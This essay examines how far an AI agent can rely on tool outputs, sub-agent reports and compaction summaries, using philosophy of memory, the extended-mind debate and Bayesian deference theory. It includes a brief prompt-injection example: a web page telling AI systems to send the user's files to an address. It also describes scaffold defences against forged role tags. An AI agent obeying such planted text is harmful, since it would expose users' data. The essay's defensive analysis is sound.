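# Whether AI agents should treat tool outputs and copies of themselves as their own reasoning

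## What an agent produces itself and what it receives

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that runs in a loop. The model reasons about a task in writing, calls tools such as a web search or a code interpreter, reads what they return and reasons further, until it reaches an answer or stops without one. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

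On its own, a model only turns text into more text. The software around it, which developers call a scaffold or harness, does everything else. OpenAI's *Agents API*, a ready-made scaffold, runs commands and code, connects the model to outside data, summarises earlier work, hands subtasks to other instances and resumes interrupted sessions.

An agent therefore works from text it wrote itself a moment earlier, as well as text from strangers' web pages, programs, and other instances of the same model. Philosophers have long asked how far a person may rely on memory, instruments, and the word of others, and an agent faces much the same question about everything it reads.

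### A small task, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent how fast the population of Marrowby, an invented town, grew per year between the 2010 and 2020 censuses. The request enters the agent's context, which is all the text a model instance can read at a given moment. The context already contains the developer's standing instructions.

The model begins by reasoning that it needs two census counts and, because growth compounds, must take the tenth root of their ratio and subtract one. Dividing the total growth by ten would overstate the rate. This reasoning is also added to the context.

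Next the agent calls a search tool. The scaffold runs the search and adds the tool return, which is the text that the tool sends back. Here it is an extract from the town council's website that lists Marrowby's population as 50,000 in 2010 and 61,000 in 2020. The model could not have produced these numbers by reasoning. At most it can compare them with whatever it retained about Marrowby from its training.

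The agent then writes a line of code, (61,000 / 50,000)^(1/10) − 1, and an interpreter returns 0.0201, or about 2.0% a year. This result combines the council's numbers, the agent's choice of formula and the interpreter's arithmetic. If the agent had used the cruder formula, dividing the total growth of 22% by ten, the interpreter would have done that calculation just as accurately and returned 0.022.

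The growth rate is misleading if the town annexed a neighbour during the period, so the agent asks a sub-agent to check. A sub-agent is a model instance that takes on part of a task and reports back. This one searches the council's records and reports in one paragraph that the boundaries did not change. The agent can read that paragraph but not the records it is based on.

The agent then runs a test that the user supplied. The test program compounds the rate over ten years from the 2010 count, compares the result with the 2020 count and returns "passed". Such a test is an external verifier, a procedure outside the model that accepts or rejects a piece of work. This one takes both counts as given, so it checks only the arithmetic.

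Suppose, finally, that Marrowby is one of two hundred towns on the user's list. In describing how its coding agent Codex works, OpenAI explains that the prompt grows with the conversation, while every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that it can use in one call. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and exhaust that window. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the scaffold has the model summarise its work so far and starts a new context from the summary. The instance that carries on has only one line about Marrowby: 2.0% a year, boundaries unchanged, test passed.

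That line is convenient but leaves out a lot. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the summary keeps decisions and unresolved bugs and leaves out redundant tool outputs. Anthropic also warns that aggressive compaction can drop details that only later prove important. If the summary of Marrowby omits the address of the council's page, the later instance cannot easily find out where 61,000 came from, and it may not have the number at all.

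### One stream of text

Each step of the task is mechanically the same. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, the model writes a message addressed to a tool, then the scaffold appends the tool's response to the conversation as a new message and calls the model again. This repeats until the model marks a message as the end of its turn. InfoQ (2026) reports that in Codex, the scaffold appends the model's reasoning to the prompt along with the tool calls, so the model receives its earlier reasoning the same way it receives the search results.

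*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes what a model reads as a single stream of tokens containing developers' instructions, users' requests, retrieved pages and the model's own reasoning. Role tags divide this stream by marking whether the text that follows is from the system, the user, a tool, or the model's own reasoning or answer. Each tag also carries a rule for how the model should treat the text. According to the paper, user text comes from outside, may be hostile and needs a response. Reasoning text is the model's own thoughts, which it should trust and act on. Tool text is outside content that the model should take into account but never obey.

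The tags do not come from the model. OpenAI specifies that the application always sets the role of a message, and that developers may send "assistant" messages which the model never generated. A tag that marks text as the model's own thus records what the scaffold or the developer declared, and the declaration can be false. (OpenAI has since reorganised the document around five values, as it announced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* in October 2026.)

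Roles also determine which messages have the authority to give instructions. In the 2025 version, system messages outrank developers' messages, which outrank users'. Tool messages and the assistant's own messages have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates some to them. This is compatible with the rule that a model should act on its own reasoning. An agent that has concluded "I need the tenth root" computes it because the step serves the user's request. The conclusion informs what the agent does next, but it has no more authority as a command than a sentence on the council's website.

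Tags are part of the same stream as other text, which can therefore imitate them. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* describes how the company's agent software counters this. If a line in a sub-agent's report begins like a new conversational turn, the scaffold inserts a backslash so that the line cannot pass for one. Models do not reliably follow the tags even when the scaffold sets them correctly.

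### Copies and what they share

A copy of an agent is another instance with the same weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how a model responds to a given text. In practice, a copy shares anywhere from almost none to all of the agent's context.

Claude Code offers both ends of that range. According to Anthropic, an ordinary sub-agent does not see the conversation or the files that the main agent has read. It works from a task message written by the main agent, plus some standing project instructions. A fork inherits the system prompt, the tools, the model and the entire message history. Both kinds return only a final report, which saves a lot of space in the main agent's context. According to Anthropic's guide to context engineering, a sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000.

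The choice matters for Marrowby because an ordinary sub-agent that looks into the boundaries has never read the council's page and might find a different count in the census office's own tables. A fork starts with the figure of 61,000 in its context, along with the formula and every assumption the agent has made.

Not every sub-agent is a copy. In the service described in OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, all sub-agents use the same model as the original request. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the general-purpose sub-agent runs on the same model as the main conversation, but developers can assign another model to sub-agents they define, and some built-in helpers run on a smaller one. If the chosen model is unavailable, a sub-agent can finish its work on a fallback model, and its report then starts with a note about the switch.

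The instance that wrote the one-line summary of Marrowby was also a copy, unless the scaffold changed models in between. It had the same weights as its successor but much more context, which the successor cannot read.

| Text in the context | What produced it | Usual role tag | What the agent can inspect |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Reasoning about the formula | This instance | The model's own reasoning | Every written step |
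| The two census counts | The council's website | Tool | The extract |
| The result 0.0201 | An interpreter running the agent's code | Tool | The code and its inputs |
| The report on boundaries | A sub-agent, often a copy | Tool, or an automated notification | The final report |
| "Passed" | The user's test program | Tool | The verdict, and the test if the agent can open it |
| The summary | An earlier instance, usually a copy | Depends on the scaffold | The summary |

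An input's tag does not reliably show where the input came from. A stranger's web page and a report from an identical model can arrive under the same tag, although an agent has quite different reasons to rely on each.

### Believing, obeying and counting as independent

The proposal that an agent should treat a tool output or a copy's report "as its own reasoning" may mean any of three things. It may mean that the agent accepts the content as a premise without checking it further, or that it lets the text direct what it does next. It may also mean that the agent doesn't count the report's agreement as independent evidence, just as it wouldn't count having the same thought twice as a second piece of evidence.

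In an agent's own thinking, trusting information and following instructions usually go together, which makes the phrase "treat as its own reasoning" sound clearer than it is. With outside text, the two can easily separate. Suppose a council's web page lists census figures and, below them, tells AI systems to send the user's files to some address. The figures may still be sound, so the agent should use them and ignore the instruction.

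Claude Code applies this separation to reports from sub-agents. According to Anthropic, a sub-agent's result arrives under a header stating that any instructions or claims of approval inside it are the sub-agent's words and carry no authority from the user. The launching agent can still use the findings. In the other direction, a sub-agent treats messages from the launching agent as normal task direction and acts on them within its own permissions. Only the launching agent directs the other, even when both run on the same weights.

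The line between informing and directing is not always clear. If the interpreter returns an error with advice to install a missing package, a sensible agent may well install it. But it does so because it believes the package is missing and the user's task requires it, and it could decline if the user had forbidden installations. The demand for the user's files gives the agent no comparable reason to comply.

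It is just as ordinary for an agent to follow an instruction without believing the assumption behind it. If the user asks for a projection that assumes 70,000 inhabitants in 2025, the agent should use that number even if it doubts the figure is right.

A report can deserve belief without being independent evidence. If the agent asks a fork to confirm the 2020 count, and the fork reopens the council's page and reports 61,000, the agent may believe the report because it already believed the page, but it now has two reports from only one source. An ordinary sub-agent that finds the census office's table adds more, because the table could have shown a different number. The sub-agent is still a copy, though, and may misread a badly formatted table exactly as the agent would. Researchers can measure how far two sources tend to be wrong on the same questions, which is called their error correlation.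 A source can also be independent and deserve little belief. An estimate of Marrowby's population from its water consumption doesn't depend on the census, but it might be off by several thousand.

### Why neither blanket rule works

An agent would lose the benefit of its tools if it followed the simplest policy, which is to trust nothing from outside until it has verified it. The policy is impossible for the census counts, because the agent can check the council's page only against another page, which is also a tool return. It is possible for the arithmetic but foolish, since the agent would have to redo in written reasoning, where slips are easy, a calculation that the interpreter has already done exactly. To recheck the report on boundaries thoroughly, the agent would have to read the records the sub-agent read, filling its own context with the material that delegation was meant to keep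 out.

The opposite policy fails as soon as one number is wrong. Suppose the council's page has a misprint and the true count for 2020 was 51,000. Growth was then about 0.2% a year, a tenth of what the agent computed. Every step after the search is sound, but each makes the error harder to notice. The formula is right, the interpreter works, the boundaries did not change, and the test passes because it uses the same misprinted count. The summary then records 2.0%, and a later instance reads it as a settled result of its own earlier work.

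The agent's own reasoning is not a safe standard either. Here the agent would have done badly working out a tenth root by itself and could not have produced a census count at all, so an outside source sometimes deserves more weight than the agent's own computation. When should the agent give a piece of text the same weight as its own computation, when less and when more, given how the text was produced, what the agent can inspect of it and how its source tends to fail? The answer may differ for belief, obedience and independence, even when all three concern the same sentence.

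## When an outside record counts as one's own reasoning

Philosophers have asked a version of this question about people, which is whether remembering a conclusion differs from hearing it from someone else. Barnett (2015), in *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?*, answers with a story about a detective who examines some clues and concludes that Professor Plum committed a murder. Later, the detective tells the chief of police this without going over the clues again. Years afterwards, when he has forgotten both the clues and the conclusion, he reads in his old diary that Plum did it.

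When the detective talks to the chief, the detective's belief still rests on the clues, even though he isn't thinking about them. If the clues were poor evidence, his belief is unjustified, which for Barnett means he ought not to hold it. The chief knows only that the detective named Plum as the murderer, so he needs some reason to think the detective is sincere and reliable, or at least a default entitlement to assume so. The detective who reads the diary is in the chief's position, because he had no belief about the murder a minute earlier and formed one because of what he read.

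### Borrowing a source's reasons

Transmissivism is the view that the clues justifying the detective's belief also justify the chief's once he takes the detective's word, even though the chief has never seen them. Barnett names David Owens and Frederick Schmitt as defenders of the view and, more cautiously, includes Tyler Burge. Burge writes mainly about how a speaker's reasons affect what a hearer can know, and is equivocal about whether they also justify the hearer's belief. Much of the view's appeal comes from a comparison with memory. If a person's old reasons can go on supporting a belief over time, perhaps they can also support the belief of someone who takes that person's word.

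Barnett objects with a case called Two Sources. Sherlock asserts p, and Clouseau asserts an unrelated claim, q. Sherlock has good reasons and Clouseau doesn't, but the hearer has no evidence that favours either man. Transmissivism implies that the hearer ought to believe p and ought not to believe q. Anyone who considers q without believing it is withholding belief, so the hearer ought to believe p and withhold belief from q. But it would be plainly irrational to trust only one of the speakers with nothing to tell them apart, so rationality forbids the combination that transmissivism requires.

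*Preserving Reasons* (Longworth 2021) describes two replies available to transmissivists. Some say the hearer need not treat the speakers alike, since Sherlock's reasons now bear on what the hearer should believe. Others say they are assessing something wider than rational belief, such as knowledge. Both replies are of little use to an agent deciding what to do next, because the agent cannot act on a difference it cannot detect.

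Longworth also explores the view that a hearer who accepts Sherlock's word can come to possess Sherlock's reasons. The hearer's evidence would then favour Sherlock after all. Longworth finds this plausible but admits that it has an odd consequence, which is that some reasons for a belief become available only once a person has formed it. A source can also share its reasons in the ordinary way, by stating them, so that a chief who hears the clues can judge them for himself.

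The Two Sources argument doesn't count equally against memory. Suppose someone formed one belief on Monday for good reasons and another on Tuesday for bad ones, and still remembers everything on Wednesday. Barnett holds that the first belief is justified and the second is not. The believer can respect that difference without being irrational, because they can still recall the bad reasons and drop the belief that rests on them.

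Barnett tests whether it matters that a diary is one's own by imagining two entries by the same person, one based on good reasons and the other on bad. The writer has since forgotten everything and now reads only the two conclusions, because the reasons are on other pages. He is to blame if the second conclusion is baseless, but he still has no ground for trusting one entry over the other. The same holds for an agent that reads a note from a copy of itself. Identical weights are a reason to trust the note only to the extent that models with those weights do this kind of work well.

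In *Memory, Belief and Time*, Weatherson (2015) agrees with Barnett that memory can preserve evidence in a way that testimony cannot, but disagrees about what evidence it preserves. Weatherson learned from a computer screen that the Chicago White Sox won the 2005 World Series. He thinks the evidence he has kept is the fact that they won, regardless of what has happened to the screen. An agent's summary usually keeps facts like this one and omits how the agent learned them.

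### Otto's notebook

In distinguishing memory from a diary, Barnett assumes that a diary is outside the mind. Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The Extended Mind* that a diary can be part of the mind. Under their test, now known as the parity principle, a process outside the head counts as part of thinking if it would clearly count as such inside the head.

The main example in "The Extended Mind" compares two people going to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and walks to the same place. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. "The Extended Mind" argues that Otto also had this belief before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for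 Inga.

Not every written record qualifies. *The Extended Mind* lists four features of Otto's case:

- he rarely acts without consulting the notebook where it is relevant;
- the information is available without difficulty;
- he automatically endorses what he finds;
- he consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, which is why it is there.

Clark and Chalmers treat the first three as crucial and the fourth as debatable. They also allow that another person, such as a spouse or secretary, could hold some of one's beliefs, given enough trust, reliance and access.

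Adams and Aizawa's *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with a joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse Clark of concluding that a thing is part of a thinker's mind because it is coupled to the thinker. A motor neuron is coupled to the muscle it activates but is not part of the muscle. They argue that something belongs to the mind because of its own nature, and they propose that cognitive states must involve content that does not derive from social convention. Ink marks lack such content because their meaning depends on people agreeing on it.

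Clark (2006) disputes the charge of fallacy, and *The Extended Mind* does rely on a premise beyond coupling, namely that information counts as a belief because of the role it plays in guiding action. Accepting that premise gives a reason to count the notebook as part of the mind, but not the pencil.

The remaining dispute is whether a record's role is enough to make it part of someone's reasoning. Clark points out that people can think with mental images of overlapping circles, which represent sets only by convention. Adams and Aizawa reply that convention explains what the circles mean on paper, but not how an image in the head gets its meaning. Clark also suggests that science may yet find laws that cover both notebooks and brains, as it has found common patterns in the sizes of cities and of avalanches in sandpiles. Adams and Aizawa answer that a possibility is not evidence, and that known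 devices process information quite differently from brains.

Their criterion has an awkward result for language models, because an agent's written reasoning consists of English words, which have their meaning by convention. If that disqualifies Otto's notebook, it seems to disqualify the written reasoning too. Only what happens inside the model while it reads and writes would then count as the agent's own reasoning.

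### Larger and smaller minds

Barnett does not decide whether Otto's notebook is part of his mind, but argues that the answer settles how to judge his belief. On this account, reasons justify a person's belief only if the person holds it for those reasons. Memory normally keeps a belief together with its reasons, whereas reading a diary creates a new belief with a new reason. If Otto already believes that the museum is on 53rd Street before he looks in the notebook, he cannot believe it because the notebook lists that address. His reason must be the one he had when he wrote the address down, for instance that a trusted friend told him. Anyone who says the notebook holds Otto's beliefs should therefore say it holds his reasons too.

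Other philosophers have defined the mind more narrowly. Descartes held that the brain stores most memories in its folds, outside the immaterial mind. John Pollock rejected that dualism but still argued that only present thoughts can serve as reasons. People can hold about seven items in mind at once, so they work through a long argument a few lines at a time. By the end, their only reason for accepting an early line is that they seem to remember establishing it.

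Barnett finds it implausible that people's reasons for an opinion change whenever their attention moves, even apart from what this would imply about justification. People hold opinions for years for the same reasons, without thinking about them for most of that time. Clark and Chalmers similarly argue that one can consistently exclude the notebook only by shrinking the self to a bundle of present states.

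Pollock describes a thinker who steps through an argument with a few lines in view. In some ways this description fits an AI agent better than a person, because a language model gets its earlier reasoning back as text and can no longer see it after compaction.

### Three kinds of text in an agent's context

In the Marrowby task, the agent reasoned that growth compounds, got 0.0201 from an interpreter, and wrote in a summary for its successor that growth was 2.0% a year, the boundaries were unchanged, and the test had passed. The table applies the main views to these three kinds of text. One of these views is reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if its source is in fact reliable and the believer has no reason for doubt.

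| View | Reasoning step still in the context | Summary from an earlier instance | Calculator result |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Barnett's | As good as the reasons for the step | The reader needs grounds for trusting the summary | The reader needs grounds for trusting the calculator |
| Transmissivism | As good as the reasons for the step | As good as the earlier instance's reasons | No verdict, since a calculator has no reasons to pass on |
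| Extended mind | Part of the agent's thinking | Part of its memory if Otto's conditions hold | Part of its thinking if always at hand |
| Pollock's | Needs trust in the agent's own record | Needs trust in the summary | Needs trust in the calculator |
| Reliabilism | Depends on how reliably the agent reasons | Depends on how reliable such summaries are | Depends on how reliable the calculator is |

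The reasoning step has the best claim to be the agent's own. The model reads it as text, as it would a diary entry, but the text includes the reasons. An agent that doubts whether it should take a tenth root can reread why it decided to. Pollock's view differs from Barnett's when the step is wrong. Suppose the agent had divided the total growth by ten and got 2.2%. On Barnett's view, everything it later builds on that figure is unjustified, because the bad reason is still its reason. On Pollock's view, the later steps could be justified if the agent had good grounds for trusting its earlier work in general. Barnett's view seems better here, because the mistake is visible in the text and the agent can correct it.

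All this assumes that the agent wrote the step, but the role tag on it can be false. The Shangri La thought experiment raises a similar problem. Guardians flip a fair coin to decide whether a traveller, Hugh, goes by the mountains or by the sea. If he goes by the sea, they replace his memory of the journey with one of travelling through the mountains. Hugh goes by the mountains, and his memory is left intact. Many philosophers still think that on arrival he should be only 50% confident of his route, because he would remember mountains either way. Weatherson replies that this follows only if Hugh's evidence consists of how things seem to him now, and he rejects that assumption.

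An agent can sometimes check a record without trusting its source. If the record argues that growth compounds, the agent can work through the argument again, and the argument is valid whoever wrote it. But the agent can't detect a planted census count this way.

The views differ most over the summary. On Barnett's view, the summary is like the diary, because the successor reads a conclusion without the clues and needs grounds for thinking that such summaries are accurate. A transmissivist would say that if the earlier instance worked carefully, its reasons already justify the successor's belief. This answer is open to the objection in Two Sources, because if the summary lists a sound figure for Marrowby and a careless one for the next town in identical wording, the successor cannot tell which to believe.

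Comparing the summary to Otto's notebook looks more promising. The summary is always in the context, takes no effort to consult, and contains what an earlier instance endorsed. Whether that counts as the agent's own past endorsement depends on whether "the agent" means a single instance or the whole system that persists through compaction. Even if it means the whole system, the successor inherits only the reasons that the summary records. In Barnett's version of the example, Otto writes down both the address and who told him. If the summary omits the council's web page, the system is like someone who has forgotten the evidence, which Barnett treats as a hard case. The parallel with Otto is much closer if the scaffold saves the full transcript in a file that the successor can open.

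Counting the summary as memory would not make it independent evidence, either, or give it any authority over the agent.

The calculator result is different because nobody believed it before it appeared. Gertler separates two claims in the extended mind argument. The first is that outside devices can be part of a person's thinking, and the second is that particular beliefs can lie outside the brain. The calculator is relevant to the first claim. Clark and Chalmers say that a calculator that is always there when needed is part of a person's basic cognitive equipment. Dror and Harnad (2008), in *Offloading Cognition onto Cognitive Technology*, disagree. They restrict cognition to conscious mental states and hold that calculators let people think faster and further without becoming part of those states. They say the same of the tools a sufficiently humanlike robot would use, and they regard a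 group of such robots as separate thinkers who collaborate.

This disagreement matters little. The agent should accept the interpreter's result, 0.0201, whether or not the interpreter is part of the agent, because interpreters do arithmetic correctly.

### Whether automatic endorsement justifies trust

Automatic endorsement is the closest of Otto's conditions to a rule for agents, which would be to treat the record as memory and not question it. Adams and Aizawa quote Clark as adding that one should consider the information about as trustworthy as a clear memory. This condition describes how a person must treat a record for it to work as part of the mind, but it does not by itself give a reason to treat any particular record that way.

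If endorsing a record were enough to justify relying on it, an agent that accepted every tool output without question would be better justified than one that compared its sources. Clark and Chalmers imagine a Twin Otto who trusts his notebook exactly as Otto does but walks to the wrong street because he once wrote down 51st Street by mistake.

Record and Miller, in *Taking iPhone Seriously*, distinguish trust from trustworthiness. Their example is a driver who navigates by smartphone. A responsible driver often has to check the route actively, and the duty to check grows with the stakes, but a driver who checks no longer endorses the phone's directions automatically. Kim Sterelny argued that records in shared spaces are open to sabotage and so need guarding. In reply, Clark conceded that a notebook no longer clearly counts as part of Otto's mind once Otto starts to double-check it, though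 he thinks such doubts are rare. An agent that reads public web pages routinely has reason for such doubts, because strangers can edit what it reads.

The concession also means that an agent cannot use the extended mind argument to decide when to stop trusting a record. The record counts as part of the agent's mind only while the agent trusts it, so it would be circular to trust the record because it is part of the mind.

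Duncan Pritchard thinks Otto can earn his trust in the notebook by choosing and maintaining it with care. He asks when a reliable source gives a person knowledge, and imagines a man who reads the temperature from a broken thermometer while a hidden helper adjusts the room to match it. The man's beliefs are reliably true, but not because of any ability of his own. Pritchard argues that Otto is better off because he knows his memory is failing and has deliberately adopted the notebook. Clark (2015), in *What 'Extended Me' Knows*, points out that this creates a dilemma, because the more Otto attends to the notebook's reliability, the more it looks like an outside tool and the less it looks like memory.

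Clark answers that the checking can happen below awareness, as part of the brain's ordinary prediction of what comes next. Otto could then accept notebook entries without conscious scrutiny and still notice when something was off. This is a good answer if the checking works, but then it is the checking that justifies his trust. An agent might have something similar if training had made it able to notice suspicious results without reasoning about every result. Experiments are needed to find out whether models have this ability.

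Automatic acceptance can still be sensible where something else supports it, such as good evidence that an interpreter calculates correctly. An agent has no comparable evidence about an unfamiliar council's website. To rely on the one-line summary of Marrowby, the successor would need to know how often such summaries are right, or be able to return to the page that gave the figure of 61,000.

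## How much weight a report deserves

If an agent knows how often a source is right, it can calculate how far a report from that source should change its mind. Bayes' rule does this most simply with odds. A claim with a probability of 80% has odds of 4 to 1, because it is four times as likely to be true as false. The rule is:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting this report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false.

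### A tool that contradicts the agent

Suppose an agent is 80% sure that Marrowby's boundaries stayed the same, and a tool reports that they changed. The tool is right 95% of the time, whichever answer is correct, and its mistakes are independent of the agent's. It would then report a change 5% of the time if the boundaries had stayed the same and 95% of the time if they had changed. The likelihood ratio is 5/95, or 1/19, so the odds that the boundaries stayed the same fall from 4:1 to 4:19. That is a probability of 4/23, or about 17%, so the agent should now think the boundaries probably changed.

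A contrary report from a tool that is right only 70% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 30/70. It lowers the odds of H to 12 to 7, so the agent should keep its answer but be only about 63% sure of it. The break-even accuracy is 80%, the same as the agent's own, because a contrary report from a tool that accurate exactly cancels the agent's reasons and leaves H at 50%.

A tool that does worse than the agent can still be worth consulting. If the 70% tool agrees with the agent, confidence in H rises to about 90%.

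This assumes that the agent's confidence is well calibrated. Suppose the agent says 80% but is right on only 60% of such questions. A contrary report from the 70% tool should then lower its confidence to 39%, so it should change its answer. An overconfident agent that puts its stated confidence into the formula will keep too many wrong answers.

A single accuracy figure can mislead too, because a tool may make one kind of mistake more often than another. A keyword search might report a boundary change for 95% of the towns that had one, but also for 40% of the towns that did not. If it reports a change, the agent should still be 63% sure of H. If it reports no change, the agent's confidence should rise to 98%. The agent should therefore give little weight to a reported change and a lot to a report of no change.

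The calculation also assumes independent errors, which is a poor assumption for copies that share the agent's blind spots.

### Accuracy in disagreements

A tool that is right 95% of the time is not right in 95% of its disagreements with the agent. The table shows the expected results over 100 yes-or-no questions if the agent gets 80 right and its errors are independent of the tool's.

| Outcome | Tool right 95% of the time | Tool right 70% of the time |
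| :- | :- | :- |
| Both right | 76 | 56 |
| Only the agent right | 4 | 24 |
| Only the tool right | 19 | 14 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 6 |

When the better tool disagrees with the agent, the tool is right in 19 of 23 cases, or 83%. The weaker tool is right in only 14 of its 38 disagreements with the agent, or 37%, although it is right far more often than not overall.

In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) applies this point to agents that review their own work. A reviewer's overall reliability doesn't show how reliable it is when it overrules the agent, because those are only the cases where the two disagree. In Agolli's main example, an agent correctly infers from source code that attackers can exploit a function in a software library. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns, wrongly in this case, that investigations like this one are usually defective, but it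 identifies no specific error.

The best argument for heeding warnings, which Agolli takes from the philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, is that the agent cannot tell accurate ones from misleading ones. It must therefore heed them all or ignore them all, and heeding them does better if they are usually right. Agolli replies that an artificial agent may have another option, because the process that keeps or drops its conclusions may respond to signs of sound reasoning that its explicit self-assessment cannot use.

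Only experiments can show whether a given model has this sensitivity, and without them the argument for deferring still holds. But Agolli also argues that a warning can be a good reason to check a conclusion without being enough to overturn it. That is sensible advice for any agent that has the means to check. Here, the agent could try the exploit on a test machine.

### Adopting a source's probabilities

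Some sources report a probability instead of a plain yes or no. The simplest way to defer to them is reflection, which means adopting exactly the probability that the source is known to hold. In symbols:

P(A | the source's probability for A is x) = x

An agent that reflects a weather service becomes 70% confident of rain when it learns that the service puts the chance at 70%. To do this, the agent must think the service is good and have no information that would make it expect rain more or less than 70% of the time when the service gives that figure.

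*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains that reflection fails when the source is modest, meaning unsure whether its own opinions are the ones that deserve deference. Giving rain a 70% chance does not make a forecaster modest in this sense, because that doubt is about the weather.

Suppose an agent wants to defer to whichever of two forecasting models is better, and the first model assigns a 70% probability to the claim that it is the better one. If the agent supposes that this claim is true, it must assign the claim a probability of 100%. But reflection also requires the agent to adopt all of the first model's probabilities, including the 70% for this claim, so the agent cannot meet both requirements.

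One proposed repair, New Reflection, is to adopt the probabilities that the source would have if it learned that it was the expert. This removes the contradiction but permits deference to sources that are reliably wrong. Suppose each of two models assigns only a 20% probability to being the better one. The better model will then bet on the other. An agent that starts by giving each model a 50% chance of being better would win more often by tossing a coin than by following the better model's recommendation. The agent still satisfies New Reflection, because either model would become certain which was better if it learned that it was the expert.

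### Letting the source decide

Dorst and colleagues propose total trust, which is weaker than reflection but stronger than New Reflection. An agent totally trusts a source if, for every quantity X and every threshold t, learning that the source's estimate of X is at least t would bring the agent's own estimate to at least t:

E(X | the source's estimate of X ≥ t) ≥ t

The same then holds for estimates at or below a threshold. Total trust does not require the agent to match the source's exact figure.

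The main theorem in "Deference Done Better" is that this condition holds exactly when the agent would rather use the source's probabilities than its own for every possible decision. An example illustrates part of the proof. Suppose a source sometimes values a contract at £100 or more and otherwise values it below £95, but the agent, on learning that the source's estimate is at least £100, would expect the contract to be worth only £90. If the choice is between the contract and a certain £95, the source would take the contract whenever it valued it at £100 or more, and the agent would expect to lose £5 each time. The agent should therefore take the £95 itself, so this is a decision it would not hand over to the source.

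Total trust allows for modest sources. Suppose the agent is again undecided about which of two models is better. If the first is better, it is 90% sure that it is, and if the second is better, it is 80% sure that it is. The agent cannot reflect the better model, for the same reason as before. But in either case the better model's probability is closer to the truth than the agent's 50%, so the agent should prefer to bet with the better model's probabilities.

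The definition covers estimates of any quantity because meeting the condition for yes-or-no claims is not enough. Dorst and colleagues found a case with three possibilities, to which an agent assigns probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%. The agent follows the source across every threshold for every yes-or-no claim, even conditional ones. But a gamble that pays 29, −3 or −13 in the three cases looks good on every set of probabilities the source might have, while the agent expects to lose 0.26 on it.

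Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the source's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own on every measure of accuracy that rewards honest estimates. Expecting this on only one popular measure is a weaker condition.

These theorems assume a finite number of possibilities and exact probabilities for both the agent and the source. They also assume that whoever decides is trying to get what the agent wants. Total trust therefore means being willing to combine the source's beliefs with one's own goals, and it gives the source no authority to issue instructions.

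*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when goals differ. In one example, a woman can open a box that is equally likely to hold −5, 3 or 8, or leave it shut and get nothing. If she decides alone, she opens it and averages 2. A helper can first look in another box and rule out one of the three values. If he wanted what she wants, letting him choose would raise her average to 2.33. But he is equally likely to get 4 more or 3 less than she does from an opened box, and he chooses according to his own payoff. Her average then falls to about 1.92, so she does better deciding alone, even though he has better information.

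Herrmann and colleagues prove that handing over every decision requires near-perfect agreement in goals as well as trust in the source's beliefs, but handing over one kind of decision can make sense with much less. Their proofs assume that both parties are ideal reasoners who maximise expected value. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that this rarely holds in practice, particularly for neural networks.

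### Trusting a forecaster about rain

Most sources are good on some questions and not on others. *Local Trust*, a post based on the work of Dorst and colleagues, describes a forecaster named Alice who gives one of four probabilities of rain. Over 60 typical days, her record would look like this.

| Alice's probability of rain | Days | Days with rain | Share with rain |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| 100% | 4 | 4 | 100% |
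| 75% | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| 25% | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 0% | 12 | 0 | 0% |

It rains on 24 of the 60 days, so an agent that knows only this record starts at 40%. If it learns that Alice is at least 75% confident of rain, 24 days remain, 18 of them rainy, and its probability rises to 75%. If it learns that her figure is exactly 75%, only 20 days remain, 14 of them rainy, and its probability becomes 70%. The agent totally trusts Alice about rain but does not reflect her, because it doesn't adopt her exact figure when it learns it.

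Suppose someone offers the agent a bet each day that costs 72 cents and pays a dollar if it rains. Using only its own estimate of 40%, the agent would never bet. If Alice decided for it, she would bet on the 24 days when her figure was 75% or 100%. The agent would pay $17.28 and collect $18.00, a profit of 72 cents. If the agent saw her figure and then decided for itself, it would bet only on the four days when she was certain, and earn $1.12.

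Alice is therefore a better forecaster than the agent, but the agent can still improve on her forecasts. It knows that she is slightly overconfident when she says 75%, even though it knows nothing about the weather that she doesn't. An agent might learn the same kind of thing about a tool by seeing how the tool's past answers turned out.

This knowledge is also why the agent trusts Alice only about rain. If a 74-cent bet on rain were called off unless her forecast was exactly 75%, Alice would take it on the days she gave that forecast, but the agent would not, because it expects rain on only 70% of them. The outcome of that bet depends on Alice's forecast as well as the weather. When a source is certain of its own standing, total trust and reflection can differ only if the agent trusts the source on some questions but not all.

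The accuracy theorem also holds for a single question, but Dorst and colleagues only conjecture that totally trusting a source on a question always means being willing to let the source make every decision that depends on that question. In Alice's case, the conjecture holds for any simple bet on rain.

A tool is often reliable for fewer tasks than it appears to be. For instance, a code interpreter's accuracy in arithmetic is not evidence that the census counts it receives are right.

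### Replacing reasons or adding to them

Philosophers disagree about whether an authority's opinion should replace the reasons a person already has or be weighed with them as one more reason. Linda Zagzebski defends the first position, called the preemption view, while Jennifer Lackey and others defend the second, called the total evidence view. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) points out that many people already let a calculator replace their own calculations.

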